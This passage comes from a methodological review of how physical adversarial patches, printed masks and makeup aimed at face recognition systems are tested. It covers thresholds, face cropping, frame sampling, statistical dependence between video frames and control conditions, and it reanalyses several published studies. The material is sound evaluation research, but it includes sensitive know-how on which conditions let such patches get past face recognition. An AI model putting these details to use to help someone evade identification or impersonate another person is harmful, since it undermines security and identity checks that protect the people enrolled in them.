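| 3 → 4 | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 4 → 9 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 5 → 4 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 6 → 7 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 7 → 8 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 8 → 9 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
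| 9 → 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 10 → 3 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

Wearers 3 and 4 both reached 0.21, but the sticker raised the score by 0.29 for one and by 0.09 for the other. Wearer 7, who resembled the target most before putting the sticker on, had the third-highest score but the third-smallest rise. If testers choose targets who already look like the wearers, they will report high final scores even for a weak patch. A large rise from a low starting score can still leave the wearer well short of any usable threshold. The rise also includes any effect an ordinary sticker would have had, and testers can measure that effect only with a control patch.

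### Training, validation and test photographs

A similarity score can also come from a photograph with the pattern pasted in by software. *On adversarial patches* (Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues, 2019) reported scores for both pasted and worn patches, using grey patterns on a large eyeglass frame and on a forehead sticker. Two of the researchers wore the patches, and ArcFace was both the source model and the tested model.

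To prepare a pattern, they photographed the wearer with a printed chessboard in place of the patch and marked the corners of its squares. Software could then paste any pattern into the photograph with the right bend and tilt. The table gives mean similarities with standard errors.

| | Training | Validation | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses, to target | 0.648 ± 0.020 | 0.451 ± 0.021 | 0.363 ± 0.024 |
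| Eyeglasses, to wearer | 0.041 ± 0.052 | 0.317 ± 0.004 | 0.305 ± 0.024 |
| Eyeglasses, photographs | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Forehead, to target | 0.221 ± 0.011 | 0.421 ± 0.025 | 0.391 ± 0.021 |
| Forehead, to wearer | −0.053 ± 0.009 | 0.273 ± 0.007 | 0.323 ± 0.035 |
| Forehead, photographs | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The training column covers the photographs used to optimise the pattern, so it mainly measures how well the optimisation worked. For validation, the researchers pasted the finished pattern into new photographs of the wearer. Any drop in similarity here comes from the change of photograph, since the pattern was still digital. The physical test was the only one in which someone wore the printed patch in front of a camera.

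For the eyeglasses, similarity to the target fell by 0.197 between training and validation and by another 0.088 in the physical test. About 70% of the total loss came before printing, because the pattern had overfitted to 14 photographs. Someone who compared only the first and last columns might wrongly attribute that loss to the printer.

The forehead sticker doesn't follow this order. Its training score, 0.221, is far below its validation score. Perhaps the four training photographs showed harder head positions than the three validation ones, but Pautov and colleagues don't explain the result, and there are too few photographs to draw conclusions from it.

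It is also hard to tell how much either patch raised the score. The paper reports only that the starting similarity to the target was "always below 0.30" in the training photographs. If the same limit held for the test photographs, the eyeglasses added at least 0.06 and the forehead sticker at least 0.09, but the true rise could be several times larger. The paper's definition also allows the target to be the closest other person in the comparison set instead of a chosen one, which would raise the starting similarity.

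In both physical tests, the target scored higher than the wearer's own identity, by 0.058 and 0.068. A closed search containing both people would tend to return the target, but a system with a threshold of 0.40 would on average accept neither match. Pautov and colleagues chose the optimisation settings that worked best in the real world. If they used the same test photographs to make that choice, the test column somewhat overstates the attack's performance.

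### Mean similarity or success rate

Zheng and colleagues chose mean cosine similarity over attack success rate because it avoids "the effects caused by the threshold setting". Komkov and Petiushko had already declined to report a success rate for the same reason. They cite ArcFace thresholds in a gallery search test that range from 0.328 for a false accept rate of 1 in 10 to 0.823 for 1 in 1,000. The same patch could look dangerous or useless depending on which threshold researchers choose from this range.

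We can't tell from a mean similarity of 0.3 whether an access system would open the door. The next table applies three thresholds to the ten pairs above. These thresholds are illustrative and don't come from any particular system.

| Illustrative threshold | PadvFace successes | AdvHat successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 0.30 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.40 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

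On the same footage, PadvFace's success rate ranges from 90% to 20% depending on the similarity threshold, and it would be zero at 0.823, the strictest threshold cited for ArcFace. Its advantage over AdvHat also changes with the threshold, from about 1.3 times as many successes at 0.20 to 2.5 times as many at 0.30. The difference in mean similarity is 0.06 whatever the threshold, so Zheng and colleagues have a good case for the narrower claim that PadvFace is the stronger sticker on this model.

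The mean also doesn't show how much scores vary between wearers. If all ten had scored 0.31, the mean would be almost the same, but all ten would succeed at a threshold of 0.30 and none at 0.40. Each wearer's score is also an average over many frames, so a system that requires only one frame above the threshold might accept a wearer whose average is below it.

A related problem for dodging is that the effect of a shift depends on the system as well as the patch. *Adversarial Camouflage* suggests that a shift too small to cause an error in its own test could cause one in a search of a national identity database, where it is harder to tell so many people apart.

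Mean similarity and the share of frames recognised at a threshold measure different things, and a small study can easily report both. If it also lists every wearer's score with and without the patch, readers can apply their own threshold. Zolfi and colleagues reported both measures, using a threshold of 0.38. They had set it for a 1% false accept rate using photographs of 1,000 people with masks drawn on, because their camera would be recording masked faces.

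A test with ten wearers doesn't provide enough data to set the threshold this way. Ten people form only 45 pairs of strangers, too few to estimate a 1% error rate, and extra frames of the same people add little. The threshold has to come from a larger collection of faces processed by the same software.

### Why raw cosines don't compare across models

Each model learns its own arrangement of embeddings, so a similarity score of 0.4 can be a strong match on one model and an ordinary score between strangers on another. Zheng and colleagues used ArcFace as the source model and scored their stickers on three other models. The table shows scores averaged over the ten wearers.

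| Tested model | Bare face | PadvFace | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| MobileFace | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| CurriculumFace | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| CosFace | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The stickers changed the similarity score least on CosFace, although the attack looks strongest there if judged only by the patched faces' scores. Bare faces already scored 0.30 against their targets on CosFace, as much as patched faces did on ArcFace.

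Increases in similarity to the target aren't fully comparable between models. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports patches that raised average similarity from 0.66 to 0.77 on a ResNet50 model and from 0.18 to 0.48 on FaceNet. The increase was nearly three times as large on FaceNet, but the success rate was 27% there and 54% on ResNet50. Without a patch, a random person already scored 0.68 on ResNet50, so most ResNet50 scores are higher than the scores strangers get on FaceNet.

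One remedy is to measure the score against the distribution for strangers. If μ is the mean similarity between different people on a given model and σ the standard deviation, then

$$z=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

For aligned faces, Parlayıcı and colleagues report μ = 0.008 and σ = 0.071 on IR152, and μ = 0.052 and σ = 0.161 on FaceNet. A cosine of 0.30 is therefore about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean score for strangers on IR152, and 1.5 on FaceNet. It would exceed the threshold for a 1% false accept rate on IR152 (about 0.18) but not on FaceNet (about 0.47). Standardised scores don't replace a threshold, because the false accept rate depends on the highest-scoring strangers, whose scores may be distributed differently on each model.

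The same model can give scores on different scales if the crops differ. Croft and colleagues fed the same attacked photographs to ArcFace through several face detectors and set a separate threshold for each. With the OpenCV detector, average similarity to the original photograph was 0.39 and dodging succeeded in 66% of cases. With Dlib, dodging succeeded in 96% of cases even though average similarity was higher, at 0.56, so the threshold for Dlib crops must have been much higher.

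### Whole photographs and copied thresholds

Parlayıcı and colleagues (November 2026) examine how such details distort the literature on digital privacy tools, which slightly alter a photograph before someone posts it so that recognition systems won't match it to the person. Most of the tests measure dodging. Nobody wears or films anything, but the scoring works much as it does for patches.

The researchers examined thirteen methods published between 2021 and 2026, reading the released evaluation code where it existed. Seven methods shrink the whole photograph to the recognition model's input size. Four crop the photograph to a face detector's box, and one doesn't document how it prepares the photograph. Only TIP-IM, from 2021, detects, aligns and crops the face as deployed systems do. Three methods released no evaluation script, so the evidence for their entries is weaker.

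To test whether cropping matters, the researchers scored the same attacked photographs as whole images and as aligned crops, with a separately calibrated threshold for each. MI-FGSM, a standard attack, achieved dodging in 54.8% of cases on whole photographs and 24.4% on aligned crops. The rate for their own earlier method, which concentrates its changes on the face, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

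Resampling the photograph caused much more of this loss than cropping its edges. In a step-by-step test on 300 photographs, resampling lowered MI-FGSM's success by 26.6 points and cropping lowered it by 4.7. The aligned crop enlarges the face by a factor of about 1.28, so the software samples the pixels at different positions. Much of the change MI-FGSM makes is in fine detail that depends on those positions. On IR152, shifting the sampling grid by half an output pixel lowered its success by 55.5 points, while the face-concentrating attack lost at most 3.5 points on any model.

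On 99 photographs altered with MI-FGSM, the whole-photograph test predicted 72.0% dodging and the aligned test predicted 13.0%. Face++, a commercial service, failed to match 13.1%. The whole-photograph test can also underestimate success. TIP-IM, which optimises its changes on aligned crops, had a success rate of 17.8% on whole photographs and 42.9% on aligned ones. The usual whole-photograph test can therefore rank methods in the wrong order.

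Thresholds are the other problem. Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four, one per recognition model. The earliest copy that Parlayıcı and colleagues could date is in code from July 2021, and none of the papers that use these thresholds explains where they came from. They are labeled as giving a 1% false accept rate. The researchers checked this with 500 unaltered photographs, which form 124,750 pairs of different people.

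| Model | Copied threshold | Correct threshold, aligned | Correct threshold, whole photo | False accepts at copied threshold, aligned | False accepts at copied threshold, whole photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

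The copied thresholds are roughly right for aligned faces, but on whole photographs they falsely match between 2.3% and 5.4% of strangers. Because the photographs in this collection are not labelled with names, the researchers repeated the check on 500 celebrities with known identities, and the range on whole photographs widened to 1.5–8.9%.

If a copied threshold is too low, a table that reports both kinds of attack at that threshold understates the success of dodging and overstates the success of impersonation. Parlayıcı and colleagues reproduced two published impersonation methods and rescored the whole photographs with the correct thresholds. AMT-GAN's success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%.

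### A comparison in which the threshold cancels

Success rates are also less sensitive to changes in similarity near 0% and 100%. If an attack almost never works, a harsher test can't lower its success rate much, and if it almost always works, a large change in similarity may flip few decisions. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore measured the gap between whole-photograph and aligned scoring with a "paired cosine shift".

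Let *c* be the similarity between an altered photograph and its clean original, with the subscript W for whole-photograph processing and A for aligned processing. For dodging, the margin of success is τ − *c*, which is positive when the attack works. Moving from whole to aligned processing changes the margin by

$$\Delta m=(\tau_A-c_A)-(\tau_W-c_W)=(\tau_A-\tau_W)-(c_A-c_W)$$

For an unaltered photograph both similarities equal 1, because the software compares the image with itself. Its margin still changes by τ_A − τ_W, which has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting that baseline leaves

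$$\Delta\cos=c_W-c_A$$

A negative value means that the altered photograph stays closer to the person's identity under aligned processing than in the whole-photograph test, which therefore overstated the protection. The value doesn't depend on either threshold, so someone who disputes the calibration can still use the result.

The researchers then varied the strength of MI-FGSM, measured as the largest change it may make to any pixel, out of 255.

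| Largest pixel change | Dodging on whole photos | Change in success when aligned | Paired cosine shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | −2.7 points | −0.030 |
| 16 | 59.6% | −22.2 points | −0.037 |
| 32 | 96.3% | −5.2 points | −0.028 |

Aligned processing barely changes the success rates of the weakest and strongest attacks, but it greatly changes those of the attacks in between. The shift in cosine similarity is nearly constant. Across all six strengths, the change in success rate varied by a factor of 8.2 and the cosine shift by a factor of 1.34. However, the cosine shift doesn't measure how many people a system would fail to recognise. Parlayıcı and colleagues acknowledge that measuring that requires a threshold and a population.

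A filmed patch needs a small change to the formula, since a bare-face frame never matches the reference with a similarity of exactly 1. Let *w* be a frame with the patch, *b* a bare-face frame and *t* the target, and let 1 and 2 stand for two ways of cropping the same footage. Repeating the subtraction for impersonation gives

$$D=[s_2(w,t)-s_2(b,t)]-[s_1(w,t)-s_1(b,t)]$$

The patch's contribution is the rise in similarity over the bare face. This version subtracts the contribution with the first crop from the contribution with the second, and the thresholds cancel again. Suppose the bare face scores 0.10 with the first crop and 0.18 with the second, and the patched face scores 0.35 and 0.39. The patched score rises by 0.04, but the patch's contribution falls from 0.25 to 0.21. Parlayıcı and colleagues did not test this version. It requires the frames with and without the patch to match in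 pose and light, which happens automatically in a digital test.

### What carries over to filmed patches

The findings about thresholds apply directly to filmed patches. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured false accepts on unaltered photographs, so those results don't depend on the kind of attack. The opposite biases for dodging and impersonation and the bunching of success rates near 0% and 100% both follow from arithmetic. A filmed test that takes its threshold from another paper therefore has the same problem if its crops differ from those used to set the threshold.

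Whole-photograph scoring is less of a concern. Pautov and colleagues, Komkov and Petiushko and Zolfi and colleagues all aligned the faces before scoring them.

The losses may well differ in size for a printed patch. MI-FGSM depends on fine detail at exact pixel positions, which printing and filming would largely destroy. A patch that still works on camera has to rely on coarser shapes, and in the digital tests coarse patterns withstood the half-pixel shift far better. Coarse patterns could still lose strength when the face changes size in the crop, which a tester could measure by cropping the same footage at several scales.

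There is even less evidence for impersonation. With correct thresholds, aligned processing made no clear difference to AMT-GAN's success rate and raised DiffAM's by 8.1 points, mostly because of one recognition model. These results give no reason to expect a filmed impersonation patch to lose half its success under a different crop, as MI-FGSM did when dodging.

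## Video frames: how they are sampled, combined and counted

A ten-second recording at 30 frames per second contains 300 images of the wearer, each of which can be given a similarity score. To turn these images into a result, the tester has to decide which frames to score, how to count frames in which the software finds no face, and how many scores to combine into each accept or reject decision. The tester also has to judge how much evidence the frames provide, since 300 frames of one person provide far less evidence than one frame each of 300 people.

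### Choosing the frames

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average score over the whole recording. Xiao and colleagues worked this way when they tested printed eyeglass frames, picking 100 random frames from a video of the wearer. If a recording has *N* frames whose scores have standard deviation σ, the typical error of the average of *n* random frames, called its standard error, is

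$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

For 100 frames sampled out of 300 and σ = 0.02, the standard error is 0.0016. The formula holds even if neighbouring frames are almost identical, but it covers only the error in estimating the average of that one video. If the wearer took the patch off, put it back on and recorded again, the average could change by much more than 0.0016.

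An average over all frames of a recording gives more weight to the parts that last longer. If someone walks towards a camera and spends eight of ten seconds too far away to be recognised reliably, 80% of the frames come from that period.

Evenly spaced frames, such as every tenth one, estimate the same average. They are usually more accurate than random frames when the score drifts slowly, because they always cover the beginning, middle and end. They can mislead if something repeats at the same interval. For example, if a wearer nods once a second, a once-a-second sample would show the same pose in every frame. Zheng and colleagues took about 35 frames from each video as the camera moved along its rail. These may have been evenly spaced, but they don't give the spacing. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) describes extracting an average of 110 frames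 from each 20-second video, also without giving the spacing. The paper's reason for filming is that attackers can't keep still, so the result changes from moment to moment.

Scoring every frame removes the sampling error but doesn't show what would happen in other recordings. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) reports such a test with ordinary shop stickers, optimising only their position on the face. Wearers turned their heads, and the researchers measured the share of consecutive frames in which the system got the identity wrong. For nine people, this share ranged from 93% to 98% on FaceNet and from 82% to 87% on CosFace. The paper presents these as results for "some subjects", so the choice of people may have influenced the figures.

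Hand-picked frames show only that a success is possible. Bagley and colleagues complain that studies of physical attacks often present isolated successes, which hide how limited a patch is. If the scores in a recording average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.02, picking the best of 100 independent frames raises the reported score to about 0.30. Still photographs, like those that Pautov and colleagues scored, can have the same problem unless the researchers report every photograph they took.

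### Undetected faces and blurred frames

Suppose a recording has 200 frames. The detector finds no face in 60, the system recognises the wearer in 70, and it accepts the wearer as the target identity in 14. In the other 56, the detector finds a face but the system matches it to neither person.

| | Share of the 140 frames with a face | Share of all 200 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging | 50% | 65% |
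| Impersonation | 10% | 7% |

An impersonation attack fails in any frame where the face goes undetected, because the system can't accept a face it hasn't detected. All 200 frames therefore belong in the denominator, which gives a success rate of 7%.

For dodging, the right count depends on what the system is for and what the test is meant to measure. If a surveillance camera never finds the face, the wearer has avoided recognition, so 65% is the better figure. At a locked door, the wearer stays outside whether the system fails to find the face or fails to recognize it. A researcher who wants to know whether the patch fools the recognition model, rather than the detector, needs the 50% figure.

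Most published tests use this narrower definition. In *Adversarial Sticker*, an attack counts only if the face passes detection and a liveness check and the system then names the wrong person. Leonenkova and colleagues likewise describe an attack as successful when the camera still detects a face but can't verify the person. But leaving out frames with no detected face can hide a strong effect. If a patch prevented detection in 190 of 200 frames and the system recognised the wearer in the other ten, the dodging rate would be 0% of frames with a detected face and 95% of all frames.

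The patch may not be responsible for the missing faces, since detectors also fail when someone is far away or looking down. The bare-face control shows how often that happens. Publishing the counts of undetected, recognised and unrecognised frames for both conditions is simplest, because readers can then compute either rate. Kaznacheev and colleagues give only the share of frames misidentified, so it isn't clear how they treated frames without a detected face.

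Motion blur is harder to handle because the detector often still finds the face. Like anything else that spoils the embedding, blur tends to raise the dodging rate and lower the impersonation rate if the blurred frames are kept.

If the tested system has a quality filter, the tester should use it and treat a rejected frame like one in which no face was detected. If it has none, the tester should keep every frame in which a face was detected. A tester who wants to add a filter should set its rule before seeing any scores and apply it equally to footage with and without the patch. A filter that measures sharpness over the whole face may still respond to the printed pattern's hard edges. Measuring sharpness around an uncovered part of the face, such as the mouth, avoids this problem.

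Small, poor-quality faces can have a large effect on a rate calculated per frame. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) tested makeup instead of a printed patch, but they published results for each of their 20 wearers, which few patch studies do. Their detector accepted faces as small as 15 by 15 pixels, while the recognition model needed crops of 112 by 112 pixels. When the participants walked down a corridor without makeup, ArcFace recognised them in only 48% of the frames with a detected face, but the system had many frames to work with and identified all 20 people.

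### From frames to a decision

An attempt is one complete presentation to a system, and it ends in a single accept or reject decision. A session is one continuous recording of one wearer in one condition. A walk past a camera can be both, with about 100 frames in it. For frame scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and a threshold τ, three common rules for accepting an identity are:

- mean score: accept if the average of *s*₁ to *s*ₙ is at least τ
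- any frame: accept if the highest score is at least τ
- *k* of *n*: accept if at least *k* of the *n* scores are at least τ

The rules can disagree completely about the same footage. Take an impersonation patch whose frame scores average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.02, against a threshold of 0.30. The threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so if the scores follow a normal distribution, 0.62% of frames reach it. With 100 independent frames, the chance of at least one success is

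$$1-(1-0.0062)^{100}\approx 0.46$$

The attack therefore succeeds in 0.6% of frames and, under the any-frame rule, in 46% of attempts. Under the mean-score rule, the wearer would almost never be accepted. Under a rule of 7 frames out of 10, the chance of acceptance would be less than one in a trillion for each group of ten frames. Predicting what happens at a door requires knowing the door's rule as well as the success rate per frame.

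The any-frame rule also makes it easier for strangers to get in. If the threshold has a false accept rate of 1% for a single comparison, a stranger with 100 independent frames has a 63% chance of at least one false match. Testers who model a system with this rule need a stricter threshold, which they can set by applying the rule to videos of strangers.

Some systems average the embeddings of several frames before comparing them with the reference, which raises the score in the same way as averaging the photographs in a template. If every pair of frames has a similarity of 0.8, the average of many frames has a length of about √0.8 = 0.89. An average frame score of 0.25 then becomes 0.25/0.89 = 0.28. If the frames differ more, with a similarity of 0.65, the score becomes 0.31 and passes the threshold of 0.30. Averaging frames also needs its own threshold.

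The any-frame rule makes dodging harder, because one recognised frame is enough to raise an alarm. The system used by Guetta and colleagues raised an alert only after recognising someone in seven frames. Each person walked down the corridor once without makeup, once with random makeup and once with makeup designed for dodging. On average, ArcFace recognised the wearer in 47.57%, 33.73% and 1.22%, respectively, of the frames where a face was detected.

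The published percentages for each wearer fit whole numbers of frames, so we can work out how other alarm rules would have performed. With the dodging makeup, ArcFace never recognised 12 of the 20 wearers and recognised the other eight in one to six frames each. An any-frame alarm would have caught those eight people. The seven-frame rule caught nobody, though one person was a single frame short of an alert. The 1.22% average alone doesn't show whether the makeup would have protected everyone or only 60% of the wearers.

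### Thirty people in a corridor

Zolfi and colleagues tested their printed face masks on 15 men and 15 women. Each person walked down a long corridor seven times, once with no mask, once with each of four control masks, and once each with paper and fabric masks printed with the optimised dodging pattern. The controls were an ordinary blue disposable mask, a mask of randomly coloured pixels, and two masks printed with the lower half of a man's or a woman's face. They included the last two because the dodging pattern also resembled a face.

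A network camera recorded the corridor. The researchers used the same ArcFace model to make the pattern and to test it. They compared each frame with a reference built from two photographs of the participant and masked copies of both. The recognition rate is the share of frames with a detected face in which the participant's score passed the threshold of 0.38.

| Mask | Frames recognised |
|---|---|
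| None | 74.83% |
| Random pixels | 54.76% |
| Blue disposable | 53.04% |
| Man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Dodging pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Dodging pattern on paper | 4.61% |

To limit false alarms, the researchers treated a person as identified only if the system recognised them in at least 7 frames within a 10-frame window. By this measure, the fabric mask hid 29 of the 30 participants, while no control mask hid more than five.

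The masks printed with ordinary faces look fairly effective when results are counted by frame, but much less so when they are counted by person. The system failed to recognise the wearer in about 70% of frames, yet it still identified at least 25 of the 30 people wearing them. The two measures nearly agree for the fabric mask with the dodging pattern, which prevented recognition in 94% of frames and for 97% of people.

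These results also show that the frames weren't independent. If each frame had a separate 28.36% chance of recognition, a window of ten would contain at least seven recognised frames only 0.8% of the time. Even 50 separate windows would give only a 32% chance of identification, compared with the 83% or more observed. For the fabric mask, with a rate of 5.72%, the chance would be about one in five million per window, yet one person was identified. The recognised frames must have come in streaks or belonged mostly to certain people. Streaks are to be expected, because people are easier to recognise when they are close to the camera and facing it.

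Frame rate matters to anyone repeating the test. Ten frames last a second at 10 frames per second and a third of a second at 30, so the same rule can be strict on one camera and lenient on another. It also matters whether a frame without a detected face counts as one of the ten in the window, which isn't clear. If it does, a mask that interferes with detection makes identification less likely without affecting the recognition rate.

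Zolfi and colleagues also ran the recorded faces through other recognition models and found a similar effect. This is evidence that the pattern transfers between models, but it tells us nothing new about other wearers, because the footage shows the same 30 people on the same walks.

### Why neighbouring frames repeat one another

A tester learns almost nothing from a video frame that the previous frame didn't already show. At 30 frames per second, consecutive frames are 33 milliseconds apart, and a head turning at 10° per second moves a third of a degree in that time. The patch has the same creases and position, and the light has barely changed. Video encoders make the frames more alike, because they store most frames as differences from their neighbours.

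Spacing the frames further apart removes some of the repetition. Suppose each frame's score has a correlation of 0.9 with the next one, and the correlation falls by the same factor with every further step. A hundred consecutive frames are then worth five or six independent ones. Keeping only every tenth frame leaves ten frames, worth about five independent ones, so the tester loses very little by discarding the other 90.

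Other similarities last for the whole session. Every frame shows the same person wearing the same print of the patch, which was put on only once. Sampling frames at random, even from opposite ends of the video, doesn't remove these similarities.

In the earlier example, this kind of dependence strongly affects the chance of a success. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two frames from the same recording. The scores still average 0.25 with an overall standard deviation of 0.02, but part of the variation now comes from differences between recordings. The table assumes normal distributions and 100 frames per recording.

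| ρ | Share of frames at or above 0.30 | Chance of at least one | Average number of successful frames, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 46% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 17% | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 4% | 17 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 100 |

Averaged over many recordings, the share of successful frames does not depend on ρ. As ρ rises, the successes gather in fewer recordings, so the 46% chance that a recording contains at least one falls towards 0.6%. The makeup test shows the same pattern. With a recognition rate of 1.22% and about 100 independent frames per walk, around 70% of wearers would have had at least one recognised frame, compared with the 40% who did.

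### How many observations the frames are worth

The usual way to describe this repetition is to split each score into parts. For frame *j* of wearer *i*, write

$$s_{ij}=\mu+b_i+e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *b* is the amount by which this wearer's frames differ from it on average, and *e* is the remaining variation from frame to frame. If *b* has variance σ_b² and *e* has variance σ_e², the correlation between two frames of the same wearer is

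$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Statisticians call this the intraclass correlation. With *k* wearers and *m* frames each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{km}=\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}{km}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Without the bracket, this would be the variance for *km* independent frames. The bracket is the design effect, and dividing the number of frames by it gives the effective sample size:

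$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

For 10 wearers with 100 frames each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 1,000 frames are equivalent to about 20 independent observations. Treating all 1,000 as independent would make the reported standard error about seven times too small.

Extra frames soon stop helping. The table gives the effective sample size for ten wearers.

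| Frames per wearer | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 53 | 18 | 11 |
| 100 | 92 | 20 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 20 | 11 |

If ρ is the correlation between frames of the same wearer, each wearer can contribute at most 1/ρ effective observations, or two at ρ = 0.5, however long the video is. In a test with ten wearers, adding ten more would double the total, while filming the first ten for ten times as long would add almost nothing.

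The published results of Guetta and colleagues allow a rough estimate of ρ from real footage. Without makeup, ArcFace recognised people in 21% to 74% of frames, depending on the person. Each person had about 114 detected frames. If all frames had been independent with the same 48% chance of recognition, the standard deviation of the rates across people would have been about 5 percentage points, but it was 16.

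The variance was therefore about 11 times what it would be if the frames were independent, which makes ρ about 0.1. The roughly 2,300 frames gave as much information as about 190 independent ones. Each person made only one bare-faced walk, so the estimate can't separate lasting differences between people from differences between walks.

The ρ of 0.1 applies to yes-or-no results. The scores themselves are usually more strongly correlated, because applying a threshold discards how high each score was. If the scores are normally distributed and half of them pass the threshold, a ρ of 0.5 between scores becomes 0.33 between decisions. A patch study therefore can't use 0.1 as the ρ for its average similarity.

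The simplest solution is to average each wearer's frames and treat the averages as the data, which doesn't require ρ. Zheng and colleagues did this when they compared PadvFace with AdvHat. Their impersonation result is based on ten differences, one for each pair of wearer and target. The average advantage was 0.061 with a standard error of 0.017, which gives p = 0.005. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would appear about once in 200 such tests. The ten pairs aren't fully independent, because three people served as the target twice, but treating them as independent is much more accurate than treating hundreds of frames that way.

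### One wearer and three target identities

The physical test by Xiao and colleagues shows how much the choice of unit can change a conclusion. They compared two ways of making eyeglass patches for impersonation. TAP-TIDIMv2 optimises the pixels directly, while their new method, GenAP-DI, uses an image generator to make the pattern look like parts of a face. They expected this resemblance to help patches transfer between recognition models.

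One volunteer wore the printed frames. The researchers randomly chose three target identities from a collection of celebrity photographs and made a patch for each target with each method. They filmed the volunteer from the front and scored 100 random video frames. The source model was ArcFace, and the tested models were CosFace and FaceNet. The table gives the similarity to the target, multiplied by 100.

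| Tested model | Method | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | TAP-TIDIMv2 | 16.8 ± 1.6 | 18.2 ± 1.3 | 4.1 ± 2.0 |
| CosFace | GenAP-DI | 27.2 ± 2.2 | 21.4 ± 2.3 | 12.0 ± 2.4 |
| FaceNet | TAP-TIDIMv2 | 23.3 ± 2.4 | −3.9 ± 3.0 | 32.2 ± 2.1 |
| FaceNet | GenAP-DI | 22.8 ± 2.6 | 24.6 ± 2.0 | 33.4 ± 1.8 |

Xiao and colleagues don't define the ± values, so the calculation below assumes that they are standard deviations over the 100 frames. If they were standard errors calculated as if the frames were independent, the standard deviations would be ten times the ± values, between 13 and 30. That seems far too much variation for one person filmed from the front.

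On FaceNet, the new method's gains over the old one are −0.5, 28.5 and 1.2, an average of 9.7. Treating all the frames as independent gives this average a standard error of about 0.2:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{2.4^2+2.6^2}{100}+\frac{3.0^2+2.0^2}{100}+\frac{2.1^2+1.8^2}{100}\right)}\approx 0.19$$

By this reckoning, the gain is about 50 standard errors above zero. But the three gains differ from each other far more than the frames do. Their standard deviation is 16.3, so with the target as the unit, the standard error is 16.3/√3 = 9.4. The average gain is then only about one standard error above zero (p ≈ 0.41), with a 95% confidence interval from about −31 to 50.

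Nearly all of the average gain comes from target 2, for which the old method's patch did unusually badly. The average gain for the other two targets is 0.35. The old method may often fail in this way and the new one may prevent it, which would be a real advantage. But one patch may also have printed badly, or one pair of glasses may have sat crookedly on the volunteer's nose. More recordings with the same patch would help distinguish these explanations, but more frames from the same video would not.

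The design effect leads to the same conclusion. On FaceNet, differences between targets account for about 96% of the variation in the gains, so ρ ≈ 0.96 and the design effect is about 96. For each method, the 300 frames therefore carry about as much information as three independent observations, one per target. An estimate of ρ from three targets is very rough, but at any value near 0.96, multiple frames of the same target add little information beyond a single observation.

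The CosFace results are more consistent. The gains are all positive (10.4, 3.2 and 7.9), with an average of 7.2 and a standard error of 2.1 (p ≈ 0.08). This is weak evidence for the new method. These calculations use only the average for each target, so they hold whatever the ± values mean.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the new patches "retain high transferability" after printing and photographing. The table does show fairly high scores for some combinations of target and model, but there was no bare-face control to show how much of each score came from the patch. The results give limited evidence about which method would do better for this volunteer with other targets. They don't support statistical inference about other wearers, because variation between people can't be measured with only one person.

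## Comparison conditions: showing that the pattern itself caused the error

When a system fails to recognise someone wearing a patch, the printed pattern is only one possible cause. The patch also covers part of the face, the footage may be dark or blurred, and the model may fail on this person even without the patch. An impersonation score may also be high because the wearer already looks like the target. Testers can separate these causes by filming the same wearer in comparison conditions, or controls.

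| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Bare face | Poor footage, a model that fails on this person, or a natural resemblance to the target |
| Blank patch of the same size | Covering that part of the face is enough |
| Random pattern | Any busy print would do |
| Patch made for someone else | The effect isn't specific to this wearer or this target |
| Features copied from another person | A plain picture of a face works as well as an optimised pattern |

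A blank patch should match the adversarial one in paper, shape and position, and preferably in average colour. NIST found that black face masks caused more recognition errors than light blue ones, although it didn't have time to test colour fully. Zolfi and colleagues saw little difference between colours when they drew masks onto photographs. Average similarity was 0.40 with a blue mask, 0.41 with black and 0.43 with white.

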